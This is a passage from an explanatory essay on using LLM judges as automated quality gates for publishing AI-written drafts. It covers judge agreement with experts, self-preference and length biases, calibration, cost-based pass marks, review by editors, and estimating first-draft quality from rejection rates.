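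Most of these juries had a precision above 0.8 despite a macro-F1 below 0.6, because most of the translations were publishable to begin with. Norris and Yanishevsky don't state the proportion, but their precision, recall and F1 figures imply that about 140 of 180 segments were publishable in logistics, 292 of 340 in IT and 147 of 175 in media. Passing every segment would therefore give a precision of 0.78, 0.86 and 0.84, compared with 0.81, 0.87 and 0.87 for the error-list jury. In IT, the purpose-built jury's precision was 0.85, so the segments it passed were no more likely to be publishable than the unfiltered ones.

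Across all 695 segments, the same arithmetic shows that the error-list jury passed about 490 of the 579 good ones and caught about 35 of the 116 bad ones. Its sensitivity of 85% equals the example gate's, but its specificity is only 30%, compared with 80% for that gate. Using the jury as a gate would raise outgoing quality from 83% to 86% but would hold back 89 good translations. It would look worse than no gate on raw agreement, because it matches the linguists on 76% of segments, while passing everything would match them on 83%.

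These estimates are rough because the test sets contain so few bad translations. The Media set has about 28, so catching three more would raise its specificity by 11 points. The segments were also a convenience sample that linguists had already reviewed. Norris and Yanishevsky didn't measure how often two linguists agree because, in their view, the linguists' labels define the commercial task. That is reasonable for commercial use, but without that measurement we can't tell how much of the juries' error comes from inconsistent labels.

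Norris and Yanishevsky both work for Smartling, which has an interest in automated publication, although the main result doesn't favour the company's purpose-built prompt. The claimed benefits of fine-tuning need more caution. The paper reports recall gains of 20 points in logistics and 23.5 in media, but in both domains the recall listed without fine-tuning matches the macro-F1 to three decimal places. This looks like a copying error, and those recall figures don't fit the other results.

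### Experts as the ceiling

Editors also disagree with one another, so many studies compare a scorer's agreement with humans to the agreement between humans, which they treat as an upper limit.

Human raters agree with one another more often on factual checks than on judgements of quality, and automated scorers agree with humans more often on factual checks too. *MKA* (2026) tests AI agents on professional tasks, using rubrics made up of objective checks such as calculated values and required fields. Human raters agreed with one another on 99.8% of these checks, and the automated rater agreed with them on 96.2%. In *GDPval* (2025), experts compared finished pieces of work from their own occupations. They agreed with one another 71% of the time, and an automated grader agreed with them 66% of the time. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), a GPT-5.5 judge of research reports agreed with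 individual experts 68% of the time, more often than the experts agreed with each other (58%), but the comparison used only ten pairs of reports and 50 human judgements.

HealthBench has the largest comparison with physicians. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that HealthBench's grader, GPT-4.1, had a macro-F1 of 0.709 when deciding whether answers met the rubric's criteria. The grader agreed with physicians roughly as well as physicians agreed with each other, with both kinds of agreement ranging from 55% to 75%.

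Borgohain and Mariathas used about 61,000 verdicts from 186 physicians to find out why physicians disagree. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Differences in strictness explain little of this, since differences between individuals account for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. Missing context or an ambiguous question multiplied the odds of disagreement by about 2.5, whereas real medical uncertainty had no effect. An editor's brief that leaves out the intended reader could plausibly cause similar disagreement at a quality gate. But most of the disagreement was specific to the case, and none of the factors measured in the study predicted it well.

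Physicians agreed about clearly good and clearly bad answers but split on borderline ones. This is partly a result of the method, because the same votes were used to measure both an answer's quality and the disagreement about it. The pattern was weaker but still present when the analysis left out one vote at a time. This is important for a gate because accurate scoring matters most for drafts near the pass mark.

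Some test sets leave out pairs of texts that are close in quality. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) takes its creative writing examples from a collection that keeps a pair only if at least two of three annotators agree on the better text and the scores differ by at least 1 on a scale from 0 to 3. A judge's accuracy on those pairs will probably overstate how well it handles closer ones.

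A scorer can match a group's settled verdict more often than two members of the group match each other, so human agreement is also not a true ceiling. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapted part of HealthBench for Japan and tested nine grader setups against physicians' verdicts. Two physicians judged whether each answer met each criterion, and a further review settled their disagreements. The graders' macro-F1 against the settled verdicts ranged from 0.795 to 0.851, compared with 0.756 between the two physicians (76% raw agreement, kappa 0.51).

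The best graders seem to be about as good as a single physician, and probably not better. The two physicians agreed in 76% of cases. If the review changed only disputed verdicts, the final verdict matched both physicians in those cases and one of them in each of the rest, so the average physician matched it about 88% of the time. The comparison is imperfect because the 88% is not a macro-F1 score and the physicians helped set the standard.

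A larger or newer model wasn't always a better grader in this test. The open model Qwen3.8-27B tied for first with Claude Opus 5.5, and GPT-6.1-Sol came last. Letting a model reason at length before its verdict generally didn't help.

### Judging prose

Most gates have to judge writing quality as well as factual accuracy. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, combined five datasets into 4,729 judgements about which of two texts is better written, so guessing would get 50% right. Experts made the judgements in four of the datasets, and ordinary users made them in the fifth.

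Chakrabarty and colleagues also trained their own small scoring model on 1,000 machine-written paragraphs, each paired with a professional writer's edited version. The edited version counts as better, and each paragraph also has a quality score from 1 to 10. The average in the table covers all five datasets, including one without its own column.

| Share of pairs judged correctly (%) | Human v. AI text | AI drafts and expert edits | Human v. human text | Chatbot answers (user votes) | Average |
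|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 7.5 | 37.8 | 47.7 | 55.4 | 40.9 |
| o1 | 25.8 | 39.8 | 68.7 | 56.7 | 51.7 |
| o3 | 67.7 | 41.4 | 67.5 | 59.6 | 64.3 |
| Pangram (AI-text detector) | 100.0 | 56.5 | 47.3 | 48.4 | 65.0 |
| Trained scorer | 99.8 | 72.6 | 67.3 | 51.0 | 74.3 |

GPT-4o almost always preferred machine-written text to the human text that experts had judged better. When comparing drafts with expert edits, the test closest to what a quality gate does, all three general models did worse than guessing. The trained scorer did much better on that test, though its training examples came from the same collection as the test examples.

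The trained scorer's average of 74.3% also overstates how well it judges quality. A detector that does not measure quality scores 65.0%, because identifying machine text is enough to score well in the first column. That ability doesn't help a gate whose drafts are all AI-generated. Without that column, the trained scorer averages 68% and o3 averages 63%.

Nine professional writers then checked the trained scorer on new texts and agreed with its rankings 66% of the time overall. An individual writer chose the higher-scoring of two texts only 55% of the time when the scores were within half a point of each other, and 80% of the time when the gap exceeded three points. Drafts A and B in the earlier example are 0.03 apart on a scale from 0 to 1, which is about a quarter of a point on this scorer's scale.

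The general models in that study are now old, but current ones show the same preference for machine prose. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol compared experts' original sections of academic papers with model-written versions. They chose the model's version in 63.5% to 84.6% of cases, depending on which model wrote and which judged. The study assumes that the expert's version is better, but did not test this with readers. Rubrics tuned on expert-written sections reversed the preference, though this may be partly because the tuning made them sensitive to machine style.

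*LitReview Arena* (2026) asked experts to rank literature reviews, and they put the human-written ones first. But a Qwen model used as an automated judge gave the human reviews an Elo rating (the system used in chess) of 310 for overall usefulness and GPT-5.2's reviews 2,490. The judge was more reliable on whether a review covered the expected papers, where its scores correlated with the experts' at 0.552. It was less reliable on whether the claims were supported and whether the structure worked.

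Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, collected ratings of 100 stories written by people and 100 written by five language models. Human readers rated the two sets about equally creative, giving the human-written stories 3.16 out of 5 and the machine-written ones 3.27. A single open model served as the automated judge. It gave every machine-written story 5 out of 5 for creativity, so a gate using that score could not separate good ones from bad at any pass mark. Its ratings of the human-written stories did vary, but their rank correlation with readers' ratings was highest for how elaborate a story was, at 0.31, and practically zero for how surprising it was.

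Judges also differ in how they use a scale. In *POLARIS* (2026), a study of long stories, judges used the same rubric to score Claude Opus 4.6's stories. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave them an average of 83.0, Gemini 3 Flash 72.8 and GPT-5.4 64.4. Only the first average would clear a pass mark of 75. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also inconsistent. It scored Opus above GPT-5.4-mini on the rubric (83.0 to 74.9) but gave Opus only 9% of the wins when it compared stories in pairs.

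### Length and self-preference

Longer texts tend to score higher, even when the extra length adds nothing useful. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues, from the same year, in which some LLM judges still gave high scores to long medical answers after the experimenters paired them with unrelated questions. A publisher can easily check for this by padding some good drafts and scoring them again.

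In their own experiment, Ansari and colleagues measure self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour text from its own model. This matters at a gate if the same model writes and scores the drafts. For each answer, they take the average rank given by the other judges and subtract the rank given by the model that wrote it. A positive number means the model ranked its own answer higher than the other judges did on average. They compare ranks for the same answer because a judge that often picks its own answers may be picking the best ones.

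Eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answered 620 questions from practising physicians and then ranked all eight unlabelled answers to each question. All eight models favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places. Providing a rubric didn't remove this self-preference, and revealing which model wrote each answer slightly weakened it. In simulated consultations with patients, the average self-preference was between 0.53 and 0.62 places.

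The comparison is between models, and no physician judged which ranking is right. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, avoid this problem by using criteria that a program can check, such as whether a text contains commas. They measure how often a judge marks a criterion as met when the answer definitely fails it. Some judges were over 50% more likely to make this mistake on their own answers than on those of unrelated models. On coding tests, GPT-5 made it about 20 times as often on its own answers, although its verdicts there were 97% accurate overall.

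HealthBench's criteria have no such certain answers, so Pombal and colleagues used the majority vote of five judges as their reference. GPT-5 overrated its own answers by over 4 points out of 100, after allowing for its general strictness. An error of that size would lift Draft B in the earlier example from 0.74 to 0.78, over the pass mark. This bias affected criteria for faults more than criteria for merits, which is another reason to check a scorer's verdicts on faults. It also affected criteria about communication more than those about accuracy.

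Self-preference isn't universal, however. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) tested 20 models and found that eight favoured their own text, nine marked it down and three showed no measurable bias either way. Claude Sonnet 4.5 marked its own text down the most.

Some of the measured bias may also be ordinary error. A model that gets a hard question wrong will often fail to detect the error, whether the wrong answer is its own or another model's. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) controls for this by comparing each judge with models of similar ability. With this control, average self-preference fell by almost 99% on a set of mathematics problems, but most of the models still favoured their own answers on multiple-choice questions across many subjects. The cause may not matter much to a publisher, because a scorer that misses the same errors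 as the writing model lets bad drafts through either way. Using a scorer from a different developer is a sensible precaution, but only a comparison with editors' verdicts will show whether it helps for a particular pair of models.

### Combining judges

Using several judges helps most when they make different mistakes. Three judges that are each right 80% of the time will be right about 90% of the time by majority vote, provided their errors are independent. If they all make the same errors, the vote is still right only 80% of the time.

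Random errors are common and the easiest to average out. When Hisada and colleagues' grader judged the same answers twice against identical criteria, 7.3% of its verdicts changed. Group voting can also reduce models' bias towards their own text. In Pombal and colleagues' test, a majority vote of models from five developers was at least as accurate as each member and showed less of this bias, though some remained. The quality of the judges mattered more than their variety.

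The Smartling juries had less consistent results. Excluding the fine-tuned models, the jury's macro-F1 was higher than its best member's in four of the nine combinations of prompt and domain, equal in two and lower in three. A jury may still be the better choice, because a publisher can't be sure in advance which member will be best. With the editing-effort prompt in the IT domain, the regression gave Claude Opus 4.5 more than 60 times the weight of either other model, so the jury was effectively that one model and had an identical score.

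Agreement between judges is weak evidence that they are right. *RWGBench* (2026) tests how well models write the part of a research paper that discusses earlier work. Excluding pairs that either judge scored as a tie, GPT-5.5 ranked the two texts in the same order as Claude 95.3% of the time and as Gemini 93.4% of the time. Yet GPT-5.5 gave the highest possible writing score to a section that cited none of the papers in the human author's reference list. The judges all seem to favour fluent prose, and adding another judge would not correct that. Averaging the scores in the Arabic study wouldn't remove the judges' leniency either, since four of the five erred in that direction.

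Disagreement between judges may be more useful. Pombal and colleagues found less self-preference when they dropped the criteria on which judges often disagreed. A gate could send drafts on which judges disagree to an editor, who would also need to read some of the drafts that every judge passed.

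## Where should the pass mark be set?

The example gate's pass mark of 0.75 was arbitrary. A higher one would reject more bad drafts but also more good ones. The table below shows the results of other pass marks for the same 1,000 drafts, 400 of which are publishable. The figures are again invented, and the 0.75 row matches the earlier figures. The last column adds 9 for each false accept and 1 for each false reject.

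| Pass mark | Publishable drafts passed | False accepts | False rejects | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish everything | 400 | 600 | 0 | 5,400 |
| 0.60 | 380 | 240 | 20 | 2,180 |
| 0.75 | 340 | 120 | 60 | 1,140 |
| 0.85 | 266 | 54 | 134 | 620 |
| 0.90 | 194 | 26 | 206 | 440 |
| 0.95 | 98 | 2 | 302 | 320 |
| Publish nothing | 0 | 0 | 400 | 400 |

Each step down the table reduces false accepts but increases false rejects. No pass mark can eliminate both here, because 2 bad drafts score 0.95 or more and 20 good ones score below 0.60. A better scorer would reduce this overlap between good and bad drafts' scores.

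### The cost of each mistake

The right mix depends on what each mistake costs. Let p be the probability that a draft is publishable. Publishing it is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C(false accept). Rejecting it is a mistake with probability p, so the expected cost is p × C(false reject). Publishing is cheaper when:

**p > C(false accept) ÷ (C(false accept) + C(false reject))**

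*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives a more general version in which correct decisions can also have costs. If a false accept costs 9 and a false reject costs 1, the bar is 9 ÷ (9 + 1), or 0.9, so the gate should reject a draft that has an 80% chance of being good. Only the ratio of the costs matters, so an editor can set this bar just by judging that one bad article does as much harm as losing nine good ones.

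At these costs, the example gate's pass mark of 0.75 is a poor choice, because its mistakes cost 1,140, nearly three times as much as publishing nothing. If both kinds of mistake cost the same, the bar would be 0.5 and 0.75 would be the best pass mark in the table, with 180 mistakes in total.

Elkan warns that it is easy to measure costs from inconsistent starting points. The publisher starts with an unpublished draft. Publishing it gains 1 if it is good and loses 9 if it is bad, while discarding it changes nothing, so the bar is again 0.9. But a publisher who adds 1 for publishing a good draft and also subtracts 1 for discarding it has counted the same article twice, which lowers the bar to 9 ÷ 11, or 0.82. Costs can also differ between drafts, so a publisher might reasonably set a higher bar for medical advice than for film reviews.

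### Turning scores into probabilities

The cost rule needs a probability, and a rubric score isn't one. Draft A scored 0.77 because it earned 77 of the 100 available points, and nothing in that sum depends on how often editors approve such drafts. To find out, the publisher can ask editors to judge a sample of scored drafts and then calculate the publishable share at each score level. Matching scores to probabilities in this way is called calibration. If the editors judged all 1,000 drafts in the example, they would get these results:

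| Score | Drafts | Publishable | Share publishable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 or more | 100 | 98 | 98% |
| 0.90 to just under 0.95 | 120 | 96 | 80% |
| 0.85 to just under 0.90 | 100 | 72 | 72% |
| 0.75 to just under 0.85 | 140 | 74 | 53% |
| 0.60 to just under 0.75 | 160 | 40 | 25% |
| Below 0.60 | 380 | 20 | 5% |

Only drafts in the top score band meet the required 90% chance of being publishable. Drafts that score just over 0.90 are publishable only about 80% of the time. A publisher who confused the score with this probability and set the pass mark at 0.90 would incur a cost of 440, more than the cost of publishing nothing.

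Fitting a curve avoids sudden jumps between bands. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped logistic curve to the labelled scores. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) proposes a related correction because raw LLM predictions are unlikely to be calibrated. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) fits a separate curve for each judge on each dataset, since some judges consistently score higher or lower than people do. It uses isotonic calibration, which allows any curve that never falls as the score rises.

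Asking an LLM judge how confident it is doesn't remove the need for labels. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested three judges on detecting hallucinations in general chatbot answers without any reference text. The judges agreed with human labels 53.5% to 56.0% of the time, but gave their verdicts average probabilities of 0.91 to 0.96. Calibration would correct the overconfidence, but it couldn't make those judges better at telling good answers from bad.

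A correction that works for one kind of text may also fail on another. Temperature scaling adjusts all of a judge's probabilities with a single number, making them more or less extreme. In *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), this alone calibrated a small trained judge almost perfectly. Li, Miao and colleagues fitted a separate temperature to a small sample from each of three benchmarks. On new examples, the probabilities improved for one benchmark and got worse for the other two.

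Even a well-calibrated scorer needs recalibrating when the drafts change. Suppose the writing model gets worse, so that only 200 of 1,000 drafts are publishable, but good and bad drafts each keep their usual spread of scores. The publishable share then falls from 98% to 95% in the top score band and from 80% to 60% in the next, by the reasoning in Elkan's theorem on changing base rates.

### Sending doubtful drafts to an editor

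A gate can also leave some decisions to a person. Suppose an editor's review costs 0.3 per draft, on the same scale as the other costs, and the editor is always right. Publishing without review has a lower expected cost than review when 9 × (1 − p) is less than 0.3, which means p is above about 0.97. Rejecting without review has a lower expected cost than review when p is below 0.3. The editor should read everything in between. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) calculates the cost of review in content moderation by multiplying the reviewers' time by their hourly rate.

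In the example, the gate publishes the top band, rejects everything below 0.75 and sends the 360 drafts in between to the editor. The editor approves 242 of them and stops 118. The publisher still gets 340 good articles, as with the original gate, but 2 bad ones instead of 120. The total cost is 186, compared with 320 for the best pass mark without review.

This three-way rule comes from C. K. Chow's work on machines that read printed characters. Chow (1957) assigned weights to errors, rejections and correct readings, and looked for the system with the lowest risk. "Rejecting" an input here means declining to classify it, which corresponds to sending a draft for review at a gate. He later described the trade-off between errors and rejections in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970).

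Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2020) state Chow's rule for two classes in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, with a penalty of 1 for either error and c for declining to decide. The system accepts a draft if its probability of being good is above 1 − c, rejects it if the probability is below c, and declines to decide in between. If c is 0.3, the thresholds are 0.7 and 0.3. Making the penalty for false accepts nine times as large would raise only the upper threshold. They also point out that applying the rule requires knowing only which side of each threshold the probability falls on, not its exact value. A publisher can therefore concentrate its labelling on drafts near the two thresholds.

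The upper bar is harder to set because it depends on counting rare mistakes. If 2 of 100 drafts sampled from the top band are bad, the band's true publishable share could plausibly be anywhere from about 93% to over 99%, so the sample can't show whether it reaches 97%. A cautious publisher can set the bar using the lower end of that range. Li, Miao and colleagues tested this approach in a system where JEV, a cheap automated judge, decides the cases above a confidence threshold and passes the rest to GPT-6 Astra. With about 100 labelled examples, setting the threshold from a lower bound instead of a best estimate cut the risk of losing more than two points of accuracy from about 45% to about 5%.

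### When reviewers make mistakes

Real editors are sometimes wrong, so review costs more than the editor's time. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, add the expected cost of reviewers' mistakes. If an editor is right with probability a, whether or not the draft is good, reviewing a draft in the example costs:

**0.3 + (1 − a) × (p × 1 + (1 − p) × 9)**

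Comparing this with the cost of publishing or rejecting without review gives new bars:

| Editor's accuracy | Reject without review below | Publish without review above |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.97 |
| 95% | 0.54 | 0.96 |
| 90% | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| 80% | 0.81 | 0.93 |
| 67% | 0.90 | 0.90 |

As the editor becomes less accurate, the lower bar moves much more than the upper one. An unreliable editor who reads a weak draft may approve it, at a cost of 9, so rejecting the draft unread is safer. At an accuracy of two-thirds, the two bars meet and review is no longer worth paying for.

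If the example's editor is right 90% of the time and the bars stay the same, the total cost is 316, barely less than the 320 without review. Moving the bars lowers it to 282. The 90% figure is probably optimistic, because editors review the borderline drafts, which people disagree about most. The publisher should therefore measure editors' accuracy on the drafts they review, not on a general sample.

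Yu and colleagues tested the formula on a model that predicts whether the Columbia River is warmer than 18°C, a temperature that can harm salmon. They set a penalty of 100 for a missed warm day, 3 for a false alarm and 1 for a review. With simulated reviewers who were right 70% of the time, allowing for reviewers' mistakes reduced the share of days sent for review from 44.0% to 36.8%, and the average daily penalty from 1.99 to 1.56. By their figures, the average would have been about 2.6 with the model alone. Even these poor reviewers therefore reduced the penalty, although overall accuracy fell from 92.7% to 84.2%, so a publisher that judged review by accuracy alone would miss this kind of benefit.

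If there isn't enough time to review every doubtful draft, Yu and colleagues recommend choosing the ones where review saves the most. With the example's costs and a perfect editor, those are drafts with about a 90% chance of being good, where either automatic decision has an expected cost of 0.9. Reviewing a draft with an 80% chance saves 0.5 after paying the editor, compared with about 0.23 for one with a 53% chance, so choosing the drafts closest to fifty-fifty would waste some of the editor's time.

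### Pass marks chosen in other ways

Developers often choose the threshold that gives the highest F1 on a labelled set. In the example, F1 for the publishable class peaks at 0.79 with a pass mark of 0.75. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) proves that, for calibrated probabilities, the best threshold is half the highest achievable F1, which in the example is a probability of about 0.40. Since F1 can't exceed 1, this threshold can't exceed 0.5. Maximising F1 therefore never gives a false accept more weight than a false reject, and in the example it gives a false accept only about two-thirds as much.

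Lipton and colleagues also show that if a scorer gives every draft the same score, passing them all maximises expected F1. Under the cost rule, every draft in the example would have a p of 0.4 and be rejected, or go to a perfect editor if one were available at a cost of 0.3. Smartling's threshold search used macro-F1, which also leaves out the publisher's costs.

Examiners have long had to decide what score is good enough, and *Determining intra-standard-setter inconsistency in the Angoff method* counts more than 30 proposed ways to do it. In the widely used Angoff method, expert judges imagine a candidate who only just deserves to pass and estimate how likely that candidate is to answer each question correctly. The average of these estimates gives the pass mark.

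Editors could do the same for a rubric by imagining a draft that is only just publishable. If they expect it to earn 0.9 for accuracy, 0.8 for sourcing, 0.6 for usefulness and structure, and 0.5 for style, the weights from the earlier example give a pass mark of 0.73. Draft B, at 0.74, would now pass, but so would the inaccurate Draft A, because an Angoff pass mark doesn't stop a high score on one criterion from offsetting a low score on another.

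The method is difficult because panel members have to imagine the candidate. In *AI-Assisted Angoff Standard Setting for Multiple-Choice Examinations in Medical Education* (Kassab, Shadan and colleagues, 2026), ten trained lecturers rated the same 120 questions, and their individual pass marks ranged from 59% to 81%. Five language models gave pass marks between 66% and 72%, with almost the same average as the lecturers. However, Kassab and colleagues caution that the models may agree because they have similar training, not because they are right. Publishers can reduce the guesswork by showing the panel real drafts that editors found hard to decide on.

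Kassab and colleagues then lowered the lecturers' average from 69.1% to 64.7% to allow for measurement error in the exam, which gives borderline students the benefit of the doubt. A publisher that considers a false accept nine times as bad as a false reject should raise the mark instead. Angoff ratings estimate what a borderline draft would score, but they don't account for the harm a wrong decision would do. *Reconsidering the Cut Score of Korean National Medical Licensing Examination* describes the choice of a pass mark as policy-making, not a mathematical technique.

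A publisher may instead start with the number of articles it wants. If it needs 100 from every 1,000 drafts, it publishes the 100 with the highest scores, so the rejection rate is fixed at 90% before the model writes anything. This is a relative standard. *Standard setting*, which compares two exam methods, explains that a candidate's result under such a standard depends on how everyone else performed.

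In the example, the top 100 drafts include 98 publishable ones. If the writing model gets worse and only 200 of the 1,000 drafts are publishable, the top 100 include about 78 of them. If it improves until every draft is publishable, the gate discards 900 publishable drafts. The rejection rate is 90% in all three cases because the gate always selects the top 100. If the publisher instead sets a fixed pass mark of 0.95 because 10% of last month's drafts reached it, the rejection rate can change.

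A quota makes sense when space is limited, such as in a newsletter with room for ten items. The publisher can also require every selected draft to meet the pass mark set by the cost rule. The quota is then only a maximum, and places can stay empty instead of going to bad drafts.

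## What does a rejection rate reveal about first drafts?

Unless a gate works to a quota, its rejection rate depends on both first-draft quality and the scorer's mistakes. The example gate rejects 54% of drafts when 60% are unpublishable. A different scorer could reject 54% of a much better batch or a much worse one.

### Working back from the rejection rate

Let q be first-draft quality. The gate wrongly rejects some of the publishable drafts (a share of 1 − sensitivity) and correctly rejects some of the others (a share equal to specificity). The overall rejection rate R is therefore:

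**R = q × (1 − sensitivity) + (1 − q) × specificity**

For the example gate, this is 0.40 × 0.15 + 0.60 × 0.80 = 0.54. Solving for q gives:

**q = (specificity − R) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)**

In the example, that is 0.26 ÷ 0.65, or 0.40. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee and colleagues apply it to LLM judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. Each first draft has to be counted once in R, because retries change both the drafts and the count.

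The table below shows what a rejection rate of 60% implies for four scorers.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Implied first-draft quality | Implied outgoing quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 70% | 15% | 37% |
| 85% | 80% | 31% | 65% |
| 70% | 90% | 50% | 88% |
| 50% | 95% | 78% | 97% |

The rejection rate alone doesn't show how many first drafts are publishable. With the example gate's sensitivity and specificity, a 60% rejection rate means that about 31% are. If the scorer passes only half of the good drafts but rejects 95% of the bad ones, the same rate means that about 78% are publishable, and most of the rejected drafts are good.

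Lee and colleagues show that the pass rate overestimates q when q is below (1 − specificity) ÷ (2 − sensitivity − specificity) and underestimates it when q is above that value. For the example gate, the pass rate equals q at 57%. If 80% of first drafts were publishable, the gate would pass only 72%.

Changes in the rejection rate also understate changes in quality. If the writing model improves from 40% publishable to 60%, a 20-point gain, the example gate's rejection rate falls only 13 points, from 54% to 41%. The gate would reject 15% of drafts if all were publishable and 80% if none were. A rejection rate of 90% would imply that −15% of drafts were publishable, which is impossible. In a large batch, that would mean the scorer's sensitivity or specificity had changed or been measured badly.

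### Weak scorers and small samples

A scorer that performs at chance passes good and bad drafts at the same rate, so its rejection rate is the same whatever the quality of the drafts. Its sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, which makes the correction formula divide by zero. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) therefore requires a nonzero denominator, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that the correction assumes a judge better than random guessing.

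The estimate is unstable even when a gate performs somewhat better than chance. Used as a gate, the Smartling study's error-list jury (sensitivity about 85%, specificity about 30%) would reject 30% of drafts if none were publishable and 15% if all were, so the full range of possible quality changes the rejection rate by only 15 points. At a rejection rate of 20%, the formula puts q, the publishable share, at 67%. If the true sensitivity is 82% instead of 85%, q rises to 83%.

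Sensitivity and specificity come from labelled samples, so they have sampling errors of their own. Lee and colleagues combine these with the error in the rejection rate:

**variance of q ≈ [R(1 − R) ÷ n + (1 − q)² × specificity × (1 − specificity) ÷ m₀ + q² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) ÷ m₁] ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)²**

Here n is the number of drafts the gate scored, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of bad and good drafts in the labelled sample. With 1,000 scored drafts and 100 labelled drafts of each kind, the example gate's estimate is 40%, plus or minus about 10 points, at 95% confidence. For a scorer with the Smartling jury's error rates, the margin is about 44 points, which makes the estimate nearly useless.

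Lee and colleagues' interval adds small-sample adjustments to this formula. In 10,000 simulated repetitions, it contained the true value about 95% of the time. An interval built around the raw pass rate almost never contained it, except at a few values of q, because a bigger sample makes the raw rate more precise but doesn't reduce its bias.

*Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a real case in which the correction failed. An automated gate checking AI agents that handle customers' transactions flagged nothing in one batch, although human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. With a rejection rate of zero, the formula gives an estimate of at least 100% good output. Where the gate did flag something, the correction implied three to six times as many defects as the gate had reported. The study presents this only as a rough order of magnitude, partly because there was no measurement of how often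 the gate flagged good output. The figure of about one in five defects caught was also based on types of defect, while the gate counted individual turns in a conversation.

The correction works better with a more accurate classifier. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the correction to estimate how many of 65,704 pairs drawn from different reviewers of scientific papers were similar. In a labelled sample, its classifier correctly identified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. Even this classifier would mark about 3% of pairs as similar if none were, so the study set the corrected estimate to zero whenever the raw figure was below that level. The study also had to assume that the error rates from the 164 labelled pairs held for all the others.

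Comparing two writing models by their rejection rates takes more care, because the scorer may be more accurate on one model's drafts than on the other's. Suppose 40% of each model's drafts are publishable, and the scorer wrongly rejects 15% of those. It catches 80% of the first model's bad drafts but only 65% of the second's, because it tends to miss the same faults the second model does. The gate then rejects 54% of the first model's drafts and 45% of the second's, even though the two models are equally good. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* therefore says that anyone who uses one set of error rates for several models should justify doing so. It also recommends reporting the judge's sensitivity and specificity, with their uncertainty, alongside any corrected result.

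Estimating separate error rates takes many more labels. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) corrected the two arms of an experiment separately, with 48 labelled examples for each. The corrected difference between the arms could have been anywhere from 15 points in one direction to 20 points in the other, so the study drew no conclusion.

### Reading both piles

A publisher can estimate first-draft quality directly by having editors read random samples of both the passed and the rejected drafts, preferably without knowing which is which. Suppose they read 100 of the example gate's 460 passes and 100 of its 540 rejections. They find 26 bad drafts among the passes and 11 good ones among the rejections. Weighting each result by the size of its pile gives:

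**q ≈ 0.46 × 0.74 + 0.54 × 0.11 = 0.40**

The weights are necessary because the editors read the same number of drafts from each pile, although the piles differ in size. Ignoring the weights changes little in this example, where the unweighted estimate is 42.5% (85 good drafts out of 200). But if the gate had passed only 10% of drafts and the editors had found the same results, the correct estimate would be 17%, while the unweighted estimate would still be 42.5%.

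The standard error is:

**√(0.46² × 0.74 × 0.26 ÷ 100 + 0.54² × 0.11 × 0.89 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.026**

The 95% margin is about twice that, so first-draft quality is probably between 35% and 45%. Halving the margin would take four times as much reading. If the editors instead read 200 drafts chosen at random from the whole batch, the margin would be about 7 points. Sampling each pile separately is more precise because the gate has already partly separated the good drafts from the bad.

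For a single batch, this audit is also more precise than the correction, which had a margin of 10 points with the same number of labels. Lee and colleagues found that even with unlimited machine-scored answers, the correction often can't match the precision of using the same labels on a random sample. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both have to be above about 85% for the correction to match it, and even then it does so only for some values of q. They tested seven judges on votes from Chatbot Arena, where users choose between two chatbots' answers, and none was accurate enough. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

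A publisher can keep using the correction as the drafts change. The audit also provides the figures it needs, since the gate passed 34 of every 40 good drafts (a sensitivity of 85%) and rejected 48 of every 60 bad ones (a specificity of 80%). Suppose only 20% of the next month's drafts are publishable and the gate rejects 67%. The correction gives (0.80 − 0.67) ÷ 0.65, or 20%. Reusing the audit's shares of good drafts among passes (74%) and rejections (11%) would give 32%, because those shares depend on how many drafts were good in the first month. Prediction-powered inference, a newer method, can make a similar mistake. It would subtract the 6-point gap between the first month's pass rate and its true quality from the new pass rate of 33%, giving 27%.

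All this assumes that the scorer's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Lee and colleagues warn that changes in length, style or type of prompt could alter them. A new writing model whose errors are harder to spot would lower the specificity, and the correction would then overstate first-draft quality until a fresh audit detected the change.

Editors can't work out q by auditing only published articles, however many they read. The audit would show that 74% of the drafts the example gate passes are good, which accounts for 34 good drafts in every 100. The 54 rejected drafts could all be bad or all be good, so the share of first drafts that are good could be anywhere from 34% to 88%.

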